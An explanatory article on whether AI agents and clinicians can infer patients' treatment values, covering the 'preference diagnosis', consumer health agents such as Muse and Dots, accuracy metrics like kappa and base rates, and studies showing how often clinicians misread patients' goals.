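# How accurately AI agents can infer patients' treatment values from behavior

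## What treatment values are and why an AI agent would need to know them

Medical treatments differ in what they achieve and in the pain, risk, time and loss of independence they involve. Researchers can often measure these differences but not rank them, because the ranking depends on how much a particular patient cares about each one. Such a choice is called a preference-sensitive decision, and it depends on the patient's treatment values, meaning how much the patient cares about one outcome or burden of treatment relative to others. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person, such as booking, buying or replying, rather than only giving advice. It needs some knowledge of these values to act well on the person's health choices, and researchers can test how accurate that knowledge is.

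Atrial fibrillation is a common heart rhythm disorder in which blood pools in the heart's upper chambers and can form a clot that travels to the brain and causes a stroke. A blood thinner such as warfarin lowers the risk of stroke but raises the risk of serious bleeding. Two patients of the same age might have this diagnosis and the same estimated risks of stroke and bleeding. One nursed her husband for six years after a stroke left him unable to speak, and she would accept a substantial risk of bleeding to avoid a stroke herself. The other dreads a bleed more than a stroke, dislikes the regular blood tests that warfarin requires, and would rather accept the higher risk of stroke. If both understand the risks, she should take the drug and he may well be right to decline it, because of preferences that no further heart test would reveal.

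The man in this example is invented, but his attitude is not rare. *Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012), a report for the English health-policy charity the King's Fund, notes that many elderly patients with atrial fibrillation are far more wary of blood thinners than their doctors imagine. They worry about a bleed that is hard to stop.

### Values, preferences and goals

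A treatment preference is which option a patient wants, given their values and what they believe about the options. A false belief can therefore lead a patient to prefer a treatment that doesn't serve their values. For example, percutaneous coronary intervention, in which a cardiologist opens a narrowed heart artery from the inside, does not lower the risk of a heart attack for patients with stable disease. Yet *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, *BMJ*, 2012) cites an American study in which nearly 90% of patients believed that it did. If a patient asked for the procedure because of that belief, an agent that simply booked it would have read the preference correctly but done little for the value behind it, which is avoiding a heart attack.

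Correcting patients' beliefs about a treatment often changes whether they prefer it. In a randomized trial in Toronto, patients with stable angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries) used a decision aid, a tool that sets out the options and their outcomes and helps patients weigh them. Of those who used the aid, 58% preferred surgery or an artery-opening procedure, compared with 75% of those who did not. Better information can also make patients more likely to choose treatment. Mulley and colleagues describe a study of back pain in which the share choosing surgery fell from 47% to 32% among fully informed patients with herniated discs, who tend to recover without it, and rose from 29% to 39% among those with spinal stenosis, who tend not to. Because the two groups' choices moved in opposite directions, it seems more likely that patients had learned what surgery would do for them than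 that they had changed what they cared about. The size of such shifts is less certain than their existence. For benign prostate disease, an observational study found a 40% drop in the preference for surgery, while a later British trial found a rise but was too small to be conclusive.

A goal of care is broader than a value or a preference. It is the overall aim of treatment at a given stage of an illness, such as living as long as possible, staying able to walk and think, or being comfortable. People can often name a goal even when they could not choose between two drugs. But two people who both want above all to stay independent may still disagree about how many months of nausea that is worth, because their treatment values differ.

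Mulley and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction, between treatment preferences and outcome preferences, which are close to treatment values as defined here. Someone with a worn joint, for instance, has to weigh chronic low-level pain and routine physical therapy against a painful recovery from surgery, possible complications, and much less pain in the long run. Sometimes the two kinds of preference coincide, as when a woman who chooses mastectomy is also choosing to live without a breast. They write that patients generally express outcome preferences more easily than treatment preferences, and become more likely to express a treatment preference as they learn more. This suggests that an agent will get answers to questions about outcomes when patients have no answer to questions about treatments.

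### The preference diagnosis

Doctors usually reason, according to Mulley and colleagues, as though the right treatment T were a function of the diagnosis D alone:

T = f(D)

They propose a second input:

T = f(D<sub>M</sub>, D<sub>P</sub>)

Here D<sub>M</sub> is the medical diagnosis and D<sub>P</sub> is the "preference diagnosis", which they define as a doctor's inference of what a patient would choose if fully informed. The formula is schematic. It assigns no weights, and nobody can compute a treatment from it. A doctor has to infer D<sub>P</sub> rather than simply ask for it, because almost no patient is fully informed. The one exception they allow is a patient who is also a doctor and a leading specialist in the disease. A patient's own request is therefore strong evidence about D<sub>P</sub> but does not settle it. In the blood thinner case, D<sub>M</sub> is identical for both patients,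 and the whole difference in T comes from D<sub>P</sub>.

Mulley and colleagues add that treating the two diagnoses as equally important would be closer to the truth than letting the medical one dominate. This rule of thumb fails for a burst appendix but is more persuasive for elective surgery and long-term illness. For example, a person newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes may be asked to change many habits at once. A doctor who knows that this patient would gladly diet but has never liked exercise can start with the diet.

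A preference misdiagnosis is a mistake about what a patient would choose if fully informed. Mulley and colleagues illustrate it with two women. Linda, 58, has breast surgery and then learns that the hospital mixed up her biopsy results and she never had cancer. The hospital opens an inquiry, and she considers suing. Susan is 78 and has heart failure as well as breast cancer. She dreads surgery but follows her surgeon's advice and has a mastectomy, which goes to plan. Later, a friend her age says she chose hormone therapy instead because she thought she would probably die of something else first. Susan realizes that she would have done the same and regrets the operation, but never tells anyone. Both women had surgery they did not need, but the hospital investigated only Linda's case. Clinicians often misread patients' preferences, perhaps partly because errors like Susan's produce no complaints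 to learn from.

The same silence would mislead software. Susan's records would show that she agreed to an operation, had it and recovered. A system trained on records like hers would count her case as a success and recommend surgery to similar women.

How should a doctor make the inference, then? *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* describes three steps:

- Set aside one's own leanings, including the question "What would I do in this situation?" and the pull of whatever treatment one happens to specialize in.
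- Form a provisional guess from data, such as the priorities of other patients with the same disease, the choices of unusually well-informed patients, or a note in the record that this person is especially averse to experimental treatments.
- Talk to the patient, explain the options, watch the reactions, and revise the guess.

The 2012 article described the data for the provisional guess as "sparse to non-existent". An agent with access to someone's messages, purchases and medical records could help fill that gap, but only at the provisional stage. According to the article, such data never give a definitive answer, and conversation must follow whenever possible.

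### What patients say, what they answer and what they do

Evidence about a person's values reaches a doctor or an agent by different routes, and they fail in different ways.

Some evidence of treatment values comes from things people say unprompted. A woman might tell her sister that the last painkiller left her foggy and she would rather have the pain, or a man might tell a chatbot that he refuses to end up in a nursing home. Such remarks are in the person's own words and concern something that clearly matters to them. But they are incomplete, because people don't volunteer views about side effects they have never heard of. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* also describes a preference that a patient reports as "just an opinion based on what the patient knows at that moment", open to unrealistic hopes and fears.

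Explicit elicitation means asking patients about their values with questions designed for that purpose. The questions may be part of a decision aid or a discrete choice experiment, a survey that infers values from repeated choices between hypothetical options. Their designer can make sure they cover every outcome relevant to the decision, including those the patient would not have raised. However, patients may be answering about an illness they have only imagined. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn insist that data on priorities must come from people who are actually sick, and they doubt the value of hypothetical preferences. They also expect a serious diagnosis to change a person's priorities, so a profile that an agent compiled while its user was well may no longer fit once the user is ill.

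Behavior is another source of evidence about treatment values. It includes whether someone collects prescriptions or attends physical therapy, what they search for and buy, and which clinic they pick when three are available. An agent with access to a person's accounts would see much of this without asking for anything, but behavior can be misleading, as Susan's consent to surgery was. Suppose the man with atrial fibrillation gets a warfarin prescription and never collects it. He may fear a bleed, but he may also have found the price too high, forgotten, or failed to reach the pharmacy before it closed. Of these reasons, only the fear of bleeding is a treatment value.

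These categories sometimes overlap. A doctor who watches a patient's face while explaining an operation is observing behavior, but in a situation set up to draw it out. The distinction still matters for interpreting nearly every accuracy figure in this field, because most AI studies to date have predicted people's choices from questionnaires or practice choices in an experiment, not from everyday behavior. A high score on that task is no evidence that an agent could predict the same choices from a calendar and a pharmacy account.

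### What agents can do with a person's accounts

Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, one of two personal agents to reach consumers that month. Meta says Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). A month earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote about a future agent that understands "everything you care about" and works around the clock on the user's health, among other things.

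OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, runs inside ChatGPT. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that it can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to it. Since December 2 it has been part of the $20-a-month plan. According to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*, it can also sign in to websites through a password manager, and a separate ChatGPT feature completes purchases once the user approves them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before the user asks. Its examples include an internet bill that has crept up and a television that has dropped in price since the user bought it. Almost everyone would like that money back, so the agent hardly has to infer anything, unlike in the case of the blood thinner.

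Booking appointments is the most developed use of AI agents in health care. Zocdoc, an American scheduling company, opened its platform to AI agents in October, on the condition that they register and get the patient's consent before booking or canceling, according to Hughes (2026), in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*. Meta's Muse now uses the platform to compare doctors and book confirmed appointments among more than 200,000 providers, according to Pennic (2026), in *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta's Muse*. For some insurers, it can also check how much the patient must still pay toward the deductible before insurance contributes. Pennic also reports Zocdoc's claim that bookings by AI agents have doubled about every 12 days since early September, but without a starting count, it is hard to tell how many patients are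 involved. *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) reports that Muse can also phone to schedule an appointment and wait on hold for users with a paid subscription. Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, thinks that health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own, according to Bruce (2026), in *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*.

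Prescriptions still go through a clinician. Amazon Prime members who ask Amazon about a symptom can get a clinician's response and have a prescription delivered to their door (PYMNTS, 2026, *Amazon Fills the Prescription ChatGPT Can't*). Other agents work for institutions rather than patients. Amazon sells clinics an agent that answers patients' routine calls (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*). CVS Health and Cigna are among the companies using OpenAI's agents for work such as referrals and prior authorizations, which are an insurer's advance approval of a treatment (Landi, 2026, *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*). When a patient phones a clinic, the patient's agent may soon be talking to the clinic's agent, and only the patient's agent would have a duty to consider the patient's values.

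These systems can also use medical records. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that American users could connect hospital records and data from Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health and activity data. By default, ChatGPT asks before using the connected data in a reply, but users can turn these prompts off by choosing "always allow". It may ask for confirmation before some sensitive actions. It does not form memories directly from the records, but it can form them from conversations about health and use them to personalize later chats. In the earlier version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, health information and memories never flowed into a user's other chats. OpenAI loosened this separation because, it reports, more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the dedicated health space.

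None of these functions involves choosing a treatment, but they can affect which treatment a patient gets. An agent that books a person with back pain to see a surgeon, because the surgeon has a slot on Thursday and takes the right insurance, has made surgery more likely than if it had booked a physical therapist. Booking tools are best at handling time, location and insurance, but Mulley and colleagues list the belief that patient choice is about time and location among the errors that health policy needs to give up.

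### A user who can answer and a patient who cannot

Muse and Dots serve people who can normally reply to a message, so the agents can easily check a guess about a user's values by asking. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* argues that once a well-informed patient announces a choice that fits their stated priorities, the doctor has nothing left to infer. If the choice conflicts with those priorities, the doctor should point that out and encourage more thought. For an agent, this leaves inference the fairly modest role of noticing that a decision is preference-sensitive, working out what to ask, and catching requests that seem inconsistent with what the user has said before. The accuracy of an agent's inferences should therefore be compared with the accuracy of asking directly. However, people tire of questions, and settings like "always allow" exist because some users would rather not be asked.

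A patient with advanced dementia or a severe stroke may be unable to say what treatment they want. A surrogate, usually a relative, then decides. To help surrogates, researchers have proposed preference predictors, which are models that estimate what treatment the patient would choose. Because the patient can't be asked, a predictor has to be compared with the surrogate's guess. It might therefore improve on current practice even if it isn't accurate enough to justify not asking a healthy user. However, the patient can no longer correct its mistakes.

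The same agent could be in both positions. The woman who took the blood thinner might still have a stroke, because the drug only lowers the risk. By then, her agent might have years of her messages, bookings and pharmacy orders, which she let it access so that it could book her appointments. Her family might want to know what the agent infers from them.

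## How to score a reading of what a patient values

To measure how accurately an agent infers what a patient values, evaluators have to decide what counts as the right answer, whether to judge inferences about one patient or a group, and which score to use. These decisions can change how accurate the agent appears. For instance, one group of Dutch physicians guessed a preference correctly for 55% of their patients, which was barely better than chance and worse than giving the same answer for everyone.

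### What counts as the right answer

The simplest reference answer is the patient's stated preference. An evaluator asks patients what they want and compares the agent's guess with their reply. Medical records are a poor substitute. *Factors Associated with Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders*, which draws on interviews with 6,802 seriously ill hospital patients and their surrogates, reports that only 52% of the patients who preferred to forgo resuscitation had a do-not-resuscitate order. An agent that learned from the orders would start with the wrong answer for nearly half of these patients.

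The stated preference is the wrong reference, however, when patients misunderstand their options. Many people overestimate how often cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart, succeeds. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* (Becker, Lecheler and colleagues, 2019) pooled 11 randomized trials of videos, scripts and other ways of explaining CPR, and found that patients who received them were more likely to decline CPR. In one trial of patients with advanced cancer, 38 of the 80 who had an ordinary discussion (48%) wanted CPR, compared with 14 of the 70 who watched a three-minute video about it (20%). Sampling error aside, an agent that correctly predicted what every patient would say without the video would have been wrong about more than a quarter of their answers after it.

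It is less clear which explanation yields the "informed" answer. In two smaller trials that Becker and colleagues include, both groups got the same information in words, and also showing one group a video made no difference. Perhaps some of the change of mind in the other trials came from seeing chest compressions and not from learning the facts about them. The knowledge also fades. *Does Checklist-Guided Shared Decision Making Have a Sustained Effect* (Bissmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues, 2026) followed up Swiss hospital patients a mean of 3.2 years after a discussion of CPR. Do-not-resuscitate status was more common among patients whose physicians had used a checklist covering prognosis and values (36.1%, against 29.8% with usual care), but these patients knew no more about CPR than the others. Only about a third of the patients interviewed remembered the discussion.

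Later satisfaction can be a poor reference because it may be only loosely related to what patients wanted. For *Reliability and validity of the Patient Benefit Assessment Scale*, van der Kluit, Dijkstra and de Rooij (2021) asked older patients in a Dutch hospital for their goals, then telephoned them three months after discharge. Of those who could say how much they had benefited, 77% answered "much" or "very much", and some gave the kindness of the staff as a reason. About a third of those who had named washing and dressing as a goal now said that it did not apply to them. Satisfaction also concerns only the treatment that the patient had, so Susan would have seemed content with her mastectomy until she talked to her friend. The best reference is probably what patients say soon after a careful explanation, but it takes much more work to collect than a questionnaire reply.

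### One patient or a group

An agent needs to know what its own user prefers. A method can be bad at inferring this even if it accurately estimates how many patients prefer each option, which is what a clinic needs to plan its services. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* reports a discrete choice experiment on depression treatment in which researchers gave participants the same choice twice. The share choosing each alternative barely changed, but only 57.9% of individual choices were the same both times.

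*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) scores AI imitations of 1,052 American adults in two ways. It counts how often an imitation gave the same survey answer as the person it imitated, and separately measures distortions across the whole sample, such as too little variation between people. Always giving the most common answer was correct 59.3% of the time, but would portray everyone as agreeing. The best imitation without task-specific training reached 72.8%. The survey questions covered general social attitudes, not treatment values, and the AI worked from interviews and surveys, not records of behavior. Richer self-reports did not improve its predictions of people's choices in games played for money.

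### A worked example

Van der Velden, van Laarhoven and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis*, asked Dutch patients whether they wanted to know how likely they were to die of their cancer within a year, and asked their physicians to guess the reply. This is a preference about information, not treatment, but the arithmetic is the same. There were 518 pairs of answers:

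| | Patient prefers not to know | Patient wants to know | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician guesses "prefers not to know" | 81 | 153 | 234 |
| Physician guesses "wants to know" | 80 | 204 | 284 |
| Total | 161 | 357 | 518 |

Percent agreement is the share of correct guesses, (81 + 204) / 518 = 55%.

Luck accounts for many of these. The physicians guessed "prefers not to know" for 45.2% of patients, and 31.1% of patients gave that answer. If the guesses had nothing to do with the patients, the two would coincide in 0.452 × 0.311 = 14.0% of pairs. The same calculation for "wants to know" gives 0.548 × 0.689 = 37.8%, so chance agreement is about 52%. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect:

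κ = (0.550 − 0.518) / (1 − 0.518) = 0.066

The physicians were thus about 7% of the way from chance to a perfect score. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.16, so even this small improvement over chance may be due to sampling error.

The base rate is the share of patients who hold the most common preference, which is also the score from always guessing that preference. Here, 357 of 518 patients wanted to know, so the base rate is 69%. Guessing that every patient wanted to know would have scored 14 percentage points higher than the patients' own oncologists did.

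The stranger would still know nothing about any individual. Balanced accuracy shows this by averaging the accuracy for the two preference groups. The physicians were right about 81 of the 161 patients who preferred not to know (50.3%) and 204 of the 357 who wanted to know (57.1%), for a balanced accuracy of about 54%. The stranger would score 0% and 100% on these groups, for a balanced accuracy of 50% and a kappa of 0. So the physicians may have known slightly more about individual patients than the stranger, but they guessed "prefers not to know" far too often. They made that guess about 234 patients, 65% of whom wanted to know.

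Kappa and balanced accuracy therefore help show whether guesses contain any information about individuals, but judging whether the guesses are worth acting on requires comparing percent agreement with the base rate. Readers can't judge either if a study reports only percent agreement.

The study's design may explain some of the physicians' poor performance. They could not answer "don't know", and some had seen little of the patient. The yes-or-no question may also have been too crude to capture patients' preferences. On average, patients who preferred not to know their risk agreed more strongly with reasons for wanting complete information about their illness than with reasons for wanting limited information.

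Kappa can be very low even when agreement is high, if nearly all patients give the same answer. When van der Kluit and colleagues asked patients twice about their goals, their answers about driving matched 83% of the time, but kappa was only 0.05 because few patients had chosen that goal.

### Probabilities instead of guesses

An agent can also give a probability, such as a 70% chance that a patient wants to know. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains how to check such probabilities. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the patients to whom it assigns a 70% chance do want to know. An agent that decides when to ask its user a question needs good calibration, because otherwise it cannot tell a safe inference from a doubtful one.

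A model can be well calibrated and still fail to distinguish between patients. If it assigned 69% to every Dutch patient, it would be perfectly calibrated for that sample but wouldn't show which of them wanted to know. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher number to a randomly chosen patient who wants to know than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

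The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Assigning 69% to everyone in the Dutch sample scores 0.214. The best possible use of the physicians' guesses is to assign 72% to patients they guessed wanted to know and 65% to those they guessed did not. This scores 0.213, so the guesses barely improved the score.

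### The ceiling set by patients' inconsistency

Even an agent that understood a patient perfectly would sometimes fail to match the patient's replies, because patients do not always match their own. Suppose that a patient has a settled preference between two options, and that each time someone asks, there is a probability e, below one half, that the reply comes out wrong because the patient misreads the question or is simply tired. If these slips are independent, two replies agree when both are right or both are wrong:

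R = (1 − e)<sup>2</sup> + e<sup>2</sup>

Rearranging gives 2R − 1 = (1 − 2e)<sup>2</sup>. A perfect predictor always names the settled preference, so it matches a single reply with probability

1 − e = (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2

If R is 82%, the square root is 0.8, e is 10%, and the ceiling is 90%. The ceiling is higher than R because researchers calculate R by comparing two replies, either of which can contain a slip, but they compare a prediction with only one reply.

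The formula assumes that all patients are equally inconsistent. If 64% of patients never slipped and the other 36% answered at random, R would again be 82%, but a perfect predictor would score only 82%. With two options and independent slips, a perfect predictor's score lies somewhere between R and the value from the formula. Park and colleagues compare their AI with people's own consistency after two weeks, which was 79.5%, though a perfect predictor might score higher.

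An agent can show skill only in the gap between the base rate and the ceiling, and that gap can be very small. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer both times they were asked whether they would want a test. The ceiling under the formula is 99%, but nearly everyone in the study wanted testing, so always guessing "yes" would score close to that.

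### Noise and real changes of mind

Two replies can also differ because the patient has changed their mind. An agent should pool old and new replies if the differences are noise, since together they give a better estimate of one settled preference, but if the patient has changed their mind, pooling pulls the estimate back toward something they no longer want.

When patients are asked again after a short interval, the differences in their answers are mostly noise, but some are real changes. Van der Kluit and colleagues repeated their questions after a median of one day, and a median of 4 of the 21 goals differed (19%). The median was 3 with the same interviewer and 5 with a different one, which suggests that the interviewers caused some of the noise. Seven patients explained their discrepancies. Some had understood a question differently, for example by counting breathlessness as a difficulty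 with walking on one day but not the other. Others had changed their goals because they had learned something new or were recovering worse than they had hoped.

For longer periods, two systematic reviews of end-of-life care preferences seem to disagree. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found that more than 70% of preferences were stable in 17 of the 24 studies with usable data. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 newer studies and found 10 in which at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference at least once. But never changing is a demanding test of stability, and it gets harder to pass with every assessment. With 10% noise and no real change, 18% of patients would appear to change over two assessments, 41% over five and 52% over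 seven. Murali and colleagues found that the share of patients who changed rose by about 7 percentage points with each further assessment, and they took this as a sign of how dynamic preferences are, but noise alone could produce almost exactly the same rise.

Still, noise alone is unlikely to explain these changes, because it would lead about as many patients to switch each way. *Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative* notes that people are far more likely to move from aggressive treatment toward comfort than the reverse. Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences to forgo treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it. Murali and colleagues also link changes to patients' health, emotional state and understanding of their prognosis.

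There is much less evidence about treatment values themselves. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) conclude that researchers have focused on specific therapies at the expense of what matters most to older people. One exception is *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, in which frail older people rated the importance of six aims three times over 24 weeks. Only 61% gave a stable rating to extending life, compared with at least 80% for each of the other aims, such as comfort and independence. Most participants rated those other aims as important every time, which leaves less room for change. Patients differed most in how they rated extending life, so the instability of those ratings is a problem for an agent trying to infer their values.

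Written instructions appear more stable. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021) found in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* that 700 of 5,646 older Americans (12%) changed whether their living will limited treatment at some point in eight years. In the Swiss follow-up, 12% of patients had a different resuscitation status on record after about three years. But a document changes only when someone revises it, so these figures probably understate how many people changed their minds.

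### Errors that do different amounts of harm

Suppose two agents each misread 10 patients in 100. One causes 10 people to receive CPR they did not want, and the other causes 10 who wanted CPR to go without it. Both agents are 90% accurate. According to figures that Bissmann and colleagues cite, 15% to 34% of patients whose hearts stop in hospital survive to discharge, and up to 40% of the survivors have significant neurological deficits. Some patients who wrongly go without CPR therefore die when they could have lived, and nobody can correct the mistake afterward. Most patients who receive unwanted CPR die anyway, after an invasive procedure, and a few survive in a condition they may have dreaded more than death.

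Which error is worse depends on the patient's values, the same values the agent is trying to infer. The patient's own view may also change. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* describes a study of 50 people in which someone could rate a state of health "worse than death" and then, six months later, rate it "better than death".

Van Calster and colleagues handle unequal harms by setting a decision threshold. If wrongly withholding CPR is nine times as bad as wrongly giving it, staff should give it whenever the probability that the patient wants it is above 10%, since 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. They compare ways of deciding by their net benefit, the share of patients who rightly get an intervention minus the share who wrongly get it, with the second share weighted by its relative harm.

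In the Dutch example, the intervention is telling patients their risk. Let w be how many times worse it is to tell a patient who doesn't want to know than to not tell a patient who does. Following the physicians' guesses has a net benefit of (204 − 80w) / 518, telling everyone has (357 − 161w) / 518, and telling no one has 0. The physicians' guesses beat both alternatives only if w is between about 1.9 and 2.55. Telling everyone is best if w is lower, and telling no one is best if it is higher. Van der Velden and colleagues recommend that physicians ask patients explicitly, and more than once, whether they want to know.

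## How often clinicians and relatives get it wrong

Like the Dutch physicians who misjudged which patients wanted a prognosis, American clinicians have misread their patients. In two studies, they guessed each patient's main goal, and both times they would have been right more often if they had guessed the most common goal for everyone. Relatives seem to do better than clinicians, but in a 2007 comparison they were only as accurate as a rule that used no information about the individual patient.

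### Clinicians guessing about their own patients

For *Seriously ill patients' prioritized goals and their clinicians' perceptions of those goals* (2022), Modes, Engelberg and colleagues asked outpatients in the Pacific Northwest whether extending life or relieving pain and discomfort currently mattered more to them. The patients had a median age of 77, and each had seen their clinician at least three times in recent months. About two weeks after the latest visit, the clinician answered the same question on the patient's behalf.

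Clinicians named the right goal for 151 of 252 patients (60%). They named the opposite goal for 67 (27%) and answered "unsure" for 34 (13%). Because 196 of the patients (78%) put comfort first, answering "comfort" for every patient would have been right 18 percentage points more often than the clinicians were.

Counting those 34 unsure answers as failures may seem harsh, since admitting uncertainty is better than guessing wrong. With them excluded, clinicians were right 69% of the time, but the published totals imply that always guessing comfort would have been right for between 75% and 89% of the same patients.

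The totals imply that at least 51 of the 67 opposite guesses were about patients who wanted comfort but whose clinician thought they wanted longer life. Let b be the number of patients with the reverse error, who wanted longer life but whose clinician guessed comfort. Clinicians guessed comfort 128 times, so 128 − b of those guesses were right. They were right 151 times in all, which leaves 23 + b correct guesses of longer life. So at least b + (23 + b) = 23 + 2b patients wanted longer life. Only 56 did, so b is at most 16, and at least 67 − 16 = 51 of the opposite guesses were about patients who wanted comfort.

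Still, the guesses contained some information. For patients about whom the American clinicians made a definite guess, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) works out at about 0.3, compared with 0.07 for the Dutch physicians. The American clinicians could partly tell which patients wanted life extension, but they greatly overestimated how many did, and this lowered their accuracy more than their knowledge of individual patients raised it.

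Clinicians who reported discussing goals with the patient at the latest visit had 1.78 times the odds of guessing correctly (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 3.16). A clinician who would otherwise be right half the time would then be right 64% of the time, still well below 78%. The discussion may not account for all of the difference, since clinicians who raise the subject may already know their patients better.

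Some of the errors may have occurred because clinicians' knowledge of patients' goals was out of date. About a third of patients gave a different goal after the visit than when they joined the study, and clinicians were less likely to identify these patients' goals correctly. Another 94 patients, a quarter of those who answered the question, said they were unsure of their own goal, and Modes and colleagues left them out of the analysis. An agent required to name a goal for every user would have made one up for these 94 patients.

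*How Often Are Hospitalized Patients and Providers on the Same Page* (Figueroa, Schnipper and colleagues, 2016) found even lower agreement in a Boston hospital. Research assistants asked 109 patients on a cancer unit and in intensive care for their most important goal for the hospital stay, then asked a nurse and a physician what they thought the patient's goal was. Everyone chose from seven options, including "be cured", "live longer" and "be comfortable". Kappa was 0.09 between patients and physicians, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 0.19 between patients and nurses. All three picked the same goal in 22 cases and three different goals in 32. Given how often each group chose each goal, a kappa of 0.09 means physicians named the same goal as the patient about 31% of the time. They would have been right more often if they had always answered "be cured", which 47% of patients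 chose.

The physicians were not necessarily wrong about what these patients valued. Relatives answered for 41 of the 109 patients, so some of the "patients' goals" were also guesses. Figueroa and colleagues also point out that someone with metastatic lung cancer who is hospitalized with pneumonia may say "be cured" and mean the pneumonia, while the physician is thinking of the cancer. Other patients may have hoped for a cure because nobody had told them plainly that it was impossible. In those cases, the physician's answer might have been closer to what the patient would want if fully informed.

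Clinicians in Boston chose "be comfortable" twice as often as patients did, whereas those in the Pacific Northwest underestimated patients' wish for comfort. An agent therefore can't correct clinicians' estimates by always shifting them in the same direction.

### What the breast cancer figures count

Mulley and colleagues write that doctors believe 71% of patients with breast cancer rate keeping their breast as a top priority, while 7% of patients report this. They give figures of 96% and 59% for living as long as possible, among patients considering chemotherapy. They take both pairs from *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010), a study that set out to develop a questionnaire, not to test doctors. The doctors' figures are estimates for patients as a group, not guesses about individual patients.

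*Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment* (Lee, Levin and Sepucha, 2008) describes what appear to be the same surveys. Breast cancer survivors and health care providers each rated a list of facts and values by their importance to patients' decisions, then picked the three most important. If the later figures come from this exercise, the 71% is the share of providers who put keeping the breast among those three. The providers did not estimate how many patients would do so, or guess what any particular woman wanted.

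The group sizes fit this reading. In the survey on surgery, 10 of 14 providers would be 71% and 1 of 15 patients would be 7%. In the survey on chemotherapy and hormone therapy, 26 of 27 providers would be 96% and 10 of 17 patients would be 59%. With samples this small, the 7% is compatible with a true share from below 1% to about 32%. The difference between providers and patients is too large to be an accident of sampling, but its exact size is unreliable.

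Asking for the top three also hides how much people care about everything else. Mulley and colleagues report that no doctors believed avoiding a prosthesis was important to patients considering breast reconstruction, while 35% of patients said it was. Yet in the 2008 account, 28% of providers rated it very or extremely important, compared with 77% of patients. The zero is probably the share of providers who put it in their top three. Providers underrated this concern by either measure, but some did consider it important.

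Keeping the breast matters more to patients than the 7% figure suggests. In *Measuring decision quality*, 272 women who had a lumpectomy, which removes the tumor and leaves the breast, rated keeping the breast 6.6 out of 10 on average, while 111 women who had a mastectomy rated it 3.0. In *Association Between Surgery Preference and Receipt in Ductal Carcinoma In Situ*, women with this very early form of breast cancer gave it a median of 7, compared with 10 for reducing the chance of a recurrence and 9 for avoiding a second operation. A woman could care a good deal about keeping her breast and still leave it out of her top three priorities.

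Most women also seem to get an operation that suits their goals. In *The Quality of Decisions About Breast Cancer Surgery*, 90.9% did. The share was lower among women whose goals pointed to mastectomy (82.8%) than among those whose goals pointed to lumpectomy (93.7%), as one would expect if providers overrate the wish to keep the breast. More patients also recalled hearing about the advantages of lumpectomy (86%) than about those of mastectomy (50%). So the bias that Lee and colleagues found may well affect care, but it leads to the wrong operation in far fewer than 64% of cases, the gap between 71% and 7%.

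### Why a group gap is not an error rate

Physicians' guesses can match their patients' preferences on average and still be wrong about every patient. This would happen if half the patients wanted surgery and the physicians guessed that only the other half did.

When the guesses and the answers concern the same people, the difference between their totals sets a minimum number of errors. In the study by Modes and colleagues, 196 patients chose comfort and clinicians guessed comfort for 128, so the clinicians must have been wrong about at least 68 patients (27%). They were wrong about 101 (40%). The breast cancer surveys do not provide such a minimum, because the providers were not answering for the women who took part.

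The same caution applies to *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2015), a survey from Taiwan. Nearly 90% of 314 patients said they would favor supportive care over life-prolonging treatment at the end of life. Only 15.8% of 177 community physicians thought their patients had this preference. About half thought their patients had no preference either way, and around a third thought their patients favored prolonging life.

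These physicians were apparently describing their patients in general, so the survey cannot show how often they would misread a particular person. It does show that most of them were wrong about what most patients wanted. A physician who assumed that everyone wanted supportive care would have been right about almost nine patients in ten. However, the patients, whose mean age was 41, were imagining a terminal illness and might answer differently if they had one. Physicians and patients interested in palliative care may also have been more likely to return the questionnaire.

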